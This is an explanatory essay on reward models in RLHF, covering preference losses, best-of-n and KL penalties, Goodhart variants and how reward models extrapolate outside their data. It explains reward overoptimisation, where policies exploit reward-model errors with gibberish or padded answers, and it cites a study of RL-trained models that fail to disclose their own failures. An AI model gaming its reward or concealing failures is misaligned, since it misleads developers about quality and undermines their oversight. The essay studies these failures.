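# Extremal Goodhart and reward models outside their training data

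## What is a reward model, and how can optimising its score go wrong?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which estimates how good a human judge would find the response. Developers train the network on human comparisons between responses. They then use its score as a target, either by searching for responses that score highly or by adjusting a language model to produce such responses more often. This whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was a landmark early product of it.

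Developers use the score as a proxy for the actual quality of a response, called the true reward, which they cannot compute. The two tend to agree on responses similar to the ones people compared. Hard optimisation can produce responses unlike any of those, for which a high score may carry no information about quality. Researchers call this failure extremal Goodhart, one of four variants of Goodhart's law, an adage about using measures as targets.

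### Why developers use a learned score

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a reward for it, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, call direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they asked people to compare a small sample of the system's behaviour, trained a network on the answers, and used the network to supply the rest of the rewards. On Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and each experiment with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

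The saving is just as large for text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. Labelling the training set took thousands of hours. If people picked the best of 60,000 responses to a single prompt in a knock-out tournament, they would have to make 59,999 comparisons, nearly as many as in the entire dataset. A reward model replaces those comparisons with 60,000 automatic scores.

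Summaries can also be scored with a simpler, hand-written formula such as ROUGE, which counts the overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. On summaries from the models trained with human feedback, their larger reward model agreed with labellers 62% of the time, while two labellers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

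Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than produce it. If so, by judging a system's results instead of demonstrating the task, people can train it to do things they could not do themselves.

As of 2026, the learned reward model is one of several sources of reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it alongside AI judges, which replace the human annotators, and programmatic checks such as unit tests and maths checkers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds rubrics for open-ended tasks, in which a language model grades a response on a list of explicit criteria and a formula combines the grades into one number. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.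 Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, there is little need for a learned score. It is most useful for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which people can recognise but cannot write down as a test.

### One preference pair, from label to loss

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good human-written answers. Then they train a reward model on comparisons of answers. Finally, they optimise the language model to get higher scores from the reward model.

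The reward model usually begins as a language model too. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach one that outputs a single number. The network turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 in Meta's LLaMA 7B), and in the simplest version the new layer takes a weighted sum of that list.

The reward model is trained on preference pairs. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer. In the notation used here, x is the prompt, y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.

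To learn from the label, the training procedure needs a link between scores and choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies it:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Equal scores mean a probability of one half.

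Suppose that the reward model, before any training on comparisons, happens to score the Ramaphosa answer 0.2 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is −0.3, so the predicted probability of the judge's actual choice is σ(−0.3), or about 0.43. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = −log 0.43 ≈ 0.85.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs in the dataset. Suppose that after many adjustments the scores are 1.4 for Ramaphosa and −0.6 for Zuma. The difference is now 2.0, the predicted probability is 0.88, and the loss has fallen to 0.13.

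The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.4 and 99.4 would give the same loss as 1.4 and −0.6. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and developers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice. The Ramaphosa answer was correct (Zuma had left office in 2018), but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious than the other answer, and a network that raised its score for any of these features would lower the loss on this pair. Other pairs rule out some of the possible reasons, but not all of them. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models were biased towards length. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model preferred the improved version about 63%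 of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time.

The labels are noisy as well. In the Reddit project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for labelling errors by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the better option is.

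### Two ways of optimising the score

The language model being optimised is called the policy, and the same model before optimisation is the base policy. The simpler way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which works without changing the base policy's weights. A developer draws n responses from the base policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

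How far has this moved the output? The usual yardstick is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same responses. Writing π for the optimised policy and π₀ for the base policy,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

The divergence is calculated by taking the responses that the optimised policy produces, working out how many times likelier each is than under the base policy, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the base policy splits its output evenly between two responses and the optimised policy always gives one of them, that response has become twice as likely, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

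For best-of-n, the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to n = 60,000, where the formula gives about 11.0 − 1 = 10.0 nats.

The formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers state it as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, where the divergence can never exceed 0.69 nats but the formula grows without limit as n rises. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat. Long free-form text should usually meet this condition because any exact wording is very unlikely, but one-word answers do not.

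Best-of-n can make a response at most n times likelier than it was under the base policy, because the chance that a response appears among n draws is at most n times its chance of appearing in one. If the base policy writes a particular piece of gibberish once in a trillion responses, best-of-60,000 returns it at most six times in a hundred million, however high its score.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes the policy itself. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Each round starts from the updated policy, so small changes add up. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-n did for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they warn against using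 it to compare the two methods.

To hold the policy back, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score. Stiennon and colleagues used this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

The subtracted term, averaged over the policy's responses, is β times the KL divergence. With β = 0.1, a response that has become 100 times more likely than under the base policy loses 0.46 from its score. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep its output close to what the reward model saw in training.

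A smaller β makes the optimised policy favour high-scoring responses more strongly. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the base policy produces two responses equally often, and one scores a single point higher than the other. At β = 1, the optimised policy produces the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on whichever response has the highest score. The formula doesn't include true quality, so if a bad response has an inflated score, the penalty doesn't correct it. The penalty only makes the response less likely to the extent that the base policy rarely writes it.

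### In distribution and out of distribution

A response is in distribution if it is like the examples the reward model trained on, and out of distribution otherwise. For example, one of the Reddit posts in the summarisation dataset comes from a nervous 20-year-old with a first date at the beach the next day. An in-distribution response is a sentence or two saying that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring. The reward model trained on thousands of comparisons between summaries of that kind. An out-of-distribution response is the post's title, "First date ever, going to the beach. Would like some tips", printed twice in a row. Neither people nor ordinary summarisation models write summaries like that.

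The reward model gives the doubled title a score, as it would any string of characters. Stiennon and colleagues tested how their reward models scored single and doubled titles. The smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the single title higher 85% of the time. The larger model, with 6.7 billion, did so only 58% of the time, although it was better at predicting human preferences overall. A doubled title is a mild and harmless oddity, but the test shows that a reward model can be accurate on familiar summaries and still perform close to chance on a strange one.

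The boundary of the training data is a matter of degree, and optimisation tends to push the policy across it. Stiennon and colleagues say their comparisons covered a fairly narrow range of summaries, and Wang and colleagues say strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions that the training data barely represented. Overoptimisation means optimising past the point where true reward starts to fall. Stiennon and colleagues observed it in their summaries when the KL penalty was weak.

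### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it to control something. His observation is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording gives a mechanism, and there are several. Scott Garrabrant separated four of them in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, worked them out further:

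- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the score, so the true value is lower than predicted.
- Extremal Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy score leads to cases where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal Goodhart: someone intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention itself breaks the connection between proxy and goal.
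- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with different goals, takes advantage of the choice of proxy and breaks the connection by its own actions.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together. Best-of-n partly separates them because it only draws responses and keeps one, without intervening on anything. Unless the base policy has goals of its own, any gap between score and quality must come from ordinary scoring error, from scores that stop tracking quality on unfamiliar responses, or from both. This distinction matters in practice because a response with an overestimated score may still be the best one available, while a response for which the score has stopped tracking quality may be worse than a random draw.

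## What exactly is extremal Goodhart, and how does it differ from ordinary overestimation?

Regressional Goodhart causes overestimation even if a score is right on average and equally reliable for every kind of response. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between score and quality changes in the region that optimisation reaches. The difference is easier to see in small numerical models than in real reward models, because we know the true value in the small models.

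### Overestimation from noise alone

Let X be the true reward of a response and Z an error that is independent of it, so that the proxy score is U = X + Z. Suppose X and Z both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among responses with a score of u, X and Z must add up to u. Since they have the same distribution, each supplies half of it on average:

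E[X | U = u] = u/2.

The left-hand side is the average true reward among responses with score u. Responses that score 4 have an average true reward of only 2, but those that score 5 average 2.5, so choosing the higher-scoring response is still better on average.

The same holds for best-of-n sampling. With 100 responses, the highest-scoring response has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true reward of about 1.8. With 1,000 responses, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search widens the gap between score and true reward, but it also finds a better response on average.

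Gao and colleagues give the general formula for a normally distributed true reward:

E[X | U = u] = E[X] + (u − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Var is the variance, a measure of spread, so the fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If the noise has four times the variance of the true reward, the fraction is 1/5, and each extra point of score brings 0.2 points of true reward. The fraction can get very small but never negative. The formula is exact for normal noise. For noise confined to a narrow band, it needs a correction that becomes negligible relative to the noise variance as the band narrows.

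*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through the same case and describes such a proxy as "inefficient, but it's not doomed". This is why *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original post on the four variants, advises someone who faces only regressional Goodhart to still choose the option with the highest proxy value. To get an unbiased estimate of that option's true value, they can apply the formula or measure the option again with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. Machine learning researchers do the latter when they hold out test data.

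A growing gap between score and quality is therefore weak evidence of a problem worse than noise. Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" as true reward minus proxy reward. In the example with two standard normals, this gap averages −u/2, so it widens without limit as the score rises, even though the responses keep improving.

### A relation that holds until it reaches a boundary

Garrabrant illustrates extremal Goodhart with a normal distribution that has a boundary around it, and some numbers make the example easier to follow.

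Suppose a proxy and a goal are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. Among points with proxy value u, the goal averages 0.8u. Now suppose that no point can have proxy² + goal² above 25. This limit removes only about one point in 5,000 and leaves the correlation at 0.80 to two decimal places. Someone who fitted a line to a few thousand of the remaining points would have little reason to suspect a limit.

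| Proxy value u | Goal predicted by the line 0.8u | Highest goal that can exist | Actual average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The line meets the boundary at a proxy value of about 3.9. The average goal value starts to fall below the line slightly before that, because the boundary first cuts off the points above the line. The average peaks at about 2.7, when the proxy value is near 3.65, and then falls. At u = 4.5, no point has a goal value above 2.2, although the line predicts a higher one. At u = 5, the only point has a goal value of 0, which is the average for a random draw.

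Reaching that region takes a lot of optimisation. The best of 1,000 draws typically has a proxy value of about 3.2, where the line is still accurate, and fewer than one point in 100 million has a proxy value above 4.5. Garrabrant points out that extreme proxy values can go with poor outcomes without disturbing the overall correlation, because so few ordinary cases are extreme. Without the boundary, the average goal would keep rising along the line, which would remove the extremal effect but leave the regressional one (a goal of 2.4 at a proxy value of 3).

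His other examples are more concrete. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Humans evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce and correlated with good nutrition, but many people now eat enough of it to damage their health.

Training against a reward model moves the policy towards the extreme cases, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reward model's errors "decision-dependent".

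### Two ways for the relation to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two subtypes. In model insufficiency, the same rule connects a case's features to its quality everywhere, but the proxy simplifies that rule in a way that works only in the observed range. In a change of regime, the rule itself changes in the extreme region.

Answer length can illustrate model insufficiency. Suppose that an answer's true quality is L − 0.1L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. Quality rises with length up to 500 words, then falls, becoming negative beyond 1,000. Suppose also that the training data contain only answers of up to 200 words. The least-squares straight line over that range is 0.8L + 0.07, which stays within 0.07 of the true quality there. At 2,000 words, the line predicts a quality of about 16, but the true quality is −20.

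The small squared term barely affects quality in the observed range, so it is easy to miss. Suppose human ratings scatter around the true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 200 words. Showing that longer answers are better, at two standard errors, takes about 20 rated answers. Showing that the benefit tapers off, at the same standard, takes about 4,500. Even then, a curve fitted to those 4,500 ratings would predict the quality of a 2,000-word answer with a standard error of about 18 points.

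Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example of extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may extrapolate that pattern to answers of any length. The researchers report seeing this in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. A reward model is a much more complicated function than a straight line, and its behaviour outside the training data depends on more than that data.

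Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate a change of regime with an instrument that measures wind speed. It works properly up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it. Someone who had learned from ordinary weather how much damage goes with each reading would then underestimate the damage done by a severe storm. In their simple model of this, the goal equals the proxy plus a constant, and the constant is different above and below a threshold. The learned relation may be exactly right in the region where people observed it. In another of their examples, the change is in the wind rather than the instrument, because wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another way above the atmospheric boundary layer.

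The two subtypes need different remedies. Under model insufficiency, data from the familiar range contain some information about the bend, and a more flexible model with enough data could in principle fit it. After a change of regime, data from below the threshold can't reveal the constant that applies above it, no matter how much there is. Somebody has to collect data from above the threshold or know about the threshold from an independent source.

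The wind instrument example also shows that the definition doesn't require harm. Extremal Goodhart means that the old relation has stopped holding, and in principle the outcome could be better than the proxy predicts. Optimisation makes a worse outcome more likely, because it selects cases that the proxy scores too high over those it scores too low.

### Where the categories blur

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, disputes including the regressional variant in the list, because Goodhart's law is about a measure that ceases to be good, whereas under pure noise the measure is as good as it ever was. For example, the best basketball player may be 1.91 metres tall, and a random person of 2.13 metres may be worse. But if taller players are better on average all the way up, height remains the decent but imperfect guide it was before anyone selected on it. The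 reply favours reserving the term for failures that go beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation.

Whether a noisy measure gets worse under selection depends on how it is judged. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, judge it by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options. For a normal goal with normal noise, they prove that this correlation goes to zero as selection becomes stricter, though extremely slowly. With the example's two standard normals, the correlation is 0.71 across all responses and about 0.30 among the top 1%. The top responses have similar scores, so noise accounts for most of the differences between them. An extra point of score still brings half a point of true reward, as it does everywhere else. That rate matters more than the correlation to someone deciding whether to keep optimising,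 and by that criterion the objection is right that the measure has not got worse.

The distinction between the regressional and extremal variants has also caused confusion. When a reader asked Garrabrant whether extremal Goodhart was just a special case of regressional Goodhart, he said it was not, but that nobody can completely separate the two because regressional error is always present. Both contribute to the shortfall in his bounded example. At a proxy value of 4.5, the imperfect correlation alone would have reduced the goal value to 3.6. The boundary causes the rest of the shortfall, and only the boundary can make further optimisation reduce the goal value.

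Answer length can also involve causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues point out that longer answers might be better only because informative answers tend to be long. A policy that learns to add words without adding information then raises its score without improving quality, even at ordinary lengths. They class this as causal Goodhart and expect it to behave much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. Answers that grow longer without getting better can therefore result from either causal or extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant distinguishes the two by sampling without intervening: if someone only selects from answers that already exist, the causal failure disappears but the extremal one remains.

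### What a falling true reward indicates

In these models, when the noise is independent and of the usual light-tailed kinds, the average true reward never falls as the proxy score rises. If it does fall in practice, that suggests a cause other than ordinary overestimation.

Gao and colleagues found that their gold reward, the stand-in for true reward, first rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. The regressional formula only allows a rise, so they conclude that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart was involved. They expect that extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible, because optimisation had moved the responses out of the reward model's training distribution. This inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on elimination, and the noise may still have broken the formula's assumptions.

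Heavy-tailed noise is the best-known exception to the test, since it can make true reward fall as the score rises even when the error is independent of true reward. Light-tailed noise with an odd shape can do this too. Suppose that true reward is standard normal and that the error is equally likely to be +10 or −10. A response that scores −7 almost certainly has a true reward of 3 and an error of −10, because the alternative is a true reward of −17. Likewise, a response that scores +7 almost certainly has a true reward of −3. As the score rises from −7 to +7, average true reward therefore falls from about 3 to about −3. The test is safe for normal, uniform or exponential noise, but not for all light-tailed noise.

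A stricter test that avoids the problem is whether optimisation pushes average quality below that of the base policy. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise showing that if error is independent of true reward, selecting for a high score never does worse on average than picking at random. For any fixed error, a minimum score amounts to a minimum true reward, and keeping only the responses above a minimum can't lower their average. The argument extends to best-of-n sampling and to the ideal KL-penalised policy, because both favour responses purely for having higher scores. The shape of the noise makes no difference. So if either method does push average quality below the base policy's, the reward model's errors must depend on what it is scoring.

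Such dependence can do a lot of damage even when the errors average out. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 responses are ordinary, with a quality of 0 and a score within one point of that. The other one is gibberish with a quality of −10, and the reward model's error on it is +20 or −20 with equal probability. The errors average zero for each kind of response. But half of the gibberish scores 10 and no ordinary response scores above 1, so a large enough search for the highest score will almost always return gibberish.

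To call a failure extremal, a researcher has to show not only that it fails the stricter test, but also that the score tracked quality on familiar responses and stopped doing so on new ones. The stricter test is not enough because a reward model that overrates flattery on both familiar and unfamiliar responses can fail it too. Such a model's errors also depend on what it is scoring, and optimizing for its score could push quality below the starting point without leaving the training distribution.

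## Why do the training data not fix the score of an unfamiliar output?

Training checks a reward model's scores only on responses that people compared. Many networks fit those comparisons equally well but give different scores to other text, and the comparisons don't determine which of these networks training will produce. The score of an unfamiliar output therefore depends on things other than human preferences, such as the network's architecture and starting weights.

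### What the loss leaves open

The loss for a preference pair depends only on the scores of the two responses in it. Take any trained reward model r, and any function h that equals zero on every response in the dataset, and define

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + h(x, y).

On every training pair, r′ gives the same two scores as r, so it has the same loss. On any other output, h can take any value. For example, it could add 1,000 points to any answer that repeats the word "Ramaphosa" forty times, as long as no labelled answer does so.

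Developers test reward models on held-out pairs, but these usually come from the same source as the training pairs. If h is zero on all responses from that source, r and r′ have the same held-out accuracy too.

The loss also doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, which can differ from prompt to prompt, but this is less harmful. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had to fix the zero point because they wanted to combine the scores of several reward models. They did this by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂). But the penalty depends on the same two responses as the loss, so it puts no limit on h.

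Infinitely many functions fit any finite dataset, so the training loss does not guarantee that a reward model will score unfamiliar text sensibly. The same is true of other neural networks, which often generalise well anyway. Whether a reward model does so depends on how training selects among the functions that fit the data.

### A hundred features that never appear in training

A linear reward model makes the choice easy to follow. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features,

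r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …,

where φⱼ measures how much of feature j the response contains. The last layer of a simple reward model has this form. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting such a model to preference pairs amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, and that the pairs can only identify the directions of the weights that affect score differences. The gradient for a single weight shows why:

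∂loss/∂wⱼ = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · (φⱼ(x, y₁) − φⱼ(x, y₂)),

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. If neither response contains feature j, the last bracket is zero and the weight stays where it is.

Now suppose that 100 features, such as odd symbols or strange repetitions, never appear in the training data. Their weights start at random values, 50 of them at +0.3 and 50 at −0.3, and they are still there when training ends. Ordinary responses score within about 3 points of zero. Consider an unfamiliar text that contains 50 units of these features and nothing else:

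| How the 50 units fall | Score |
|---|---|
| Evenly, half a unit on each feature | 0 |
| Each unit on a feature picked at random | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1 |
| All on features with positive weights | +15 |
| All on features with negative weights | −15 |

Most text of this kind gets an unremarkable score. If each unit falls on a random feature, the text scores above 3 about 6% of the time, and the chance of reaching +15 is about one in a quadrillion. The highest score among 60,000 such texts would typically be about 9.

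A step-by-step search does much better. It starts from a random text, repeatedly moves one randomly chosen unit to a randomly chosen feature, and keeps each change only if the score rises. It reaches +15 after about 380 attempts on average. So the rarity of high scores among random texts offers little protection against a search for them.

If the developer retrains the model from new random weights, the text that scored +15 will usually score within a few points of zero, assuming its units were spread over all 50 positive features. Both models fit the preference data equally well.

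### Why weight decay only partly helps

The +15 depends on the weights keeping their random starting values. Developers often use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. A weight that gets no gradient then shrinks towards zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, explains that for least-squares problems with more weights than equations, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest set of weights that fits the data. An explicit penalty on the squared weights leads to the same solution when the penalty becomes very small. This solution puts no weight on features that never occur in the data, so if the linear reward model learned it, the strange text would score 0.

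Fine-tuning may be too short for weight decay to do this, however. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by one millionth. One pass over 64,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes 1,000 steps and shrinks it by 0.1%. Reducing the +15 to 3 would take about 1.6 million steps. Other settings would work faster, but decay alone has little effect unless it is strong or runs for many steps.

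The more serious difficulty is that a network's features usually overlap. Suppose that the preference data reward politeness, which the pretrained network represents as a direction u in its list of numbers. Suppose also that weight decay has found the smallest weights that fit the comparisons, which are 1 on u and 0 on every direction perpendicular to it. If each of the 100 unseen features has a cosine of +0.3 or −0.3 with u, each unit of an unseen feature adds or subtracts 0.3 points, because part of it lies along the politeness direction. A text with 50 units of the features with positive cosines therefore scores +15 again, even with weight decay.

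Stronger decay would also shrink the weight on politeness. In this example it would reduce every score by the same factor, so the strange text would still score five times as high as the best ordinary response. Some overlap between directions is also unavoidable, because a list of 4,096 numbers has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and text plausibly varies in more ways than that.

Retraining is also less informative when features are entangled. If a developer keeps the pretrained network and refits only the last layer, the overlaps and the +15 stay the same. Reward models that share a pretrained network can therefore give an output the same score even when no human preference supports it.

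### Training the same reward model twice

Researchers can train the same reward model several times and check whether the resulting models agree on unfamiliar inputs, even though nobody can list the unseen features of a real reward model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. They compare such a pipeline to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. They distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the data contain a misleading pattern that any accurate model will pick up. One of their examples of the latter is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they believed to be cancerous. Retraining on the same images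 would be expected to reproduce that fault, whereas retraining an underspecified pipeline produces different faults, even if only the random seed changes. They found such differences in every application they tested, including medical imaging and language processing.

The length bias in the summarisation project could be a structural fault, since longer answers may have won more comparisons. The 100-feature example is a case of underspecification.

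Eisenstein and colleagues ran the retraining test on reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which controlled the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on dialogues with a standard deviation of 0.6.

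The copies diverged once the researchers used them to choose responses. In best-of-16 sampling, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogues and at every model size. When one reward model picked a response, models from other pretraining runs rated it much lower than that model did. Models from the same pretraining run rated it higher than those from other runs did, and Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the models from the same run overestimated its quality. Overlapping features would produce this pattern, because models from the same pretraining run start fine-tuning from the same representation and so share many errors.

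They also tracked agreement between reward models during reinforcement learning on the summarisation task. At regular intervals they sampled five summaries per post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models from different pretraining runs.

Some of the best-of-n result is ordinary regressional Goodhart, which doesn't require unfamiliar text. Agreement could also have fallen partly because the policy's summaries became more similar in quality, so that the same errors changed their ranking more. But neither effect explains why the pretraining seed matters so much. The copies of the reward model were trained on identical preference data, and their held-out accuracy was within about a point, yet they disagreed in ways that depended on a random number chosen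 before any human comparisons were used.

A later experiment suggests that reward models can disagree even about ordinary text. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data with identical settings, starting from a language model with 2 billion parameters. The ten models gave widely varying scores to a plain, correct answer about who created Superman. That variation could come from the models' arbitrary zero points alone, but the paper also reports substantial disagreement on open-source benchmarks.

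Policies trained by reinforcement learning show the same pattern. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) compares 20 independent runs of one training procedure on a small Qwen language model. Its rate of disclosing its own failures varied 3.9 times as much between runs as its rate of solving the task. Changing only low-level details of floating-point arithmetic, with the seed and data order fixed, could change the model's disclosure behaviour. The explanation is similar to the one for reward models. Training scored task success but not disclosure, so small accidents in the training process could determine whether the model disclosed its failures.

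### How networks extrapolate

A network's architecture and gradient descent still constrain how it behaves outside the training data. Several results describe the effects of these constraints, and they seem at first to conflict.

Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones alone. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions and the output follows a straight-line formula within each one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between a classifier's outputs for different classes grow at a constant rate, and its confidence approaches 100%. If there are two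 classes and the gap grows from zero by 0.1 per unit of distance, confidence is 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at a distance of 100.

The theorem covers almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights, but it needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. Text inputs are bounded too, because a language model looks up each word fragment in a fixed table of vectors, so nobody can give it a word whose vector is 1,000 times larger than the ones it trained on.

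Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that simple ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear along any direction from the origin as soon as the input leaves the training range. They proved that this eventually happens, and how quickly, for very wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss. They also observed it in experiments with other depths and widths. If such a network were trained only on answers of up to 200 words, its score would keep rising with length beyond that point, much like the fitted line in the answer-length example.

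Xu and colleagues also found that a network can extrapolate correctly. If the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction around the origin, the network learns the right function everywhere, given enough data. When they held one input dimension at a fixed value during training, the network's predictions outside the data were wrong. A feature that is always zero in the preference pairs is fixed in the same way.

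Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, usually also contain layer normalisation or something similar, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared loss. It proves that a single layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps the expected output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded for every training set and every input. Without one, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. In small experiments, the outputs of networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with it quickly levelled off.

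A bounded score can still be wrong, as the +15 in the 100-feature example is. The researchers say that their bound may be loose. They also show that it depends on how training proceeds, and that a low training loss alone doesn't guarantee it. Even with layer normalisation, some networks have weight settings that achieve the lowest possible training loss and still give unlimited outputs on other inputs.

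The most reassuring result comes from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023). Across eight datasets, predictions often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best prediction someone could make without seeing the input. The pattern appeared in transformers as well as image networks, and with several loss functions.

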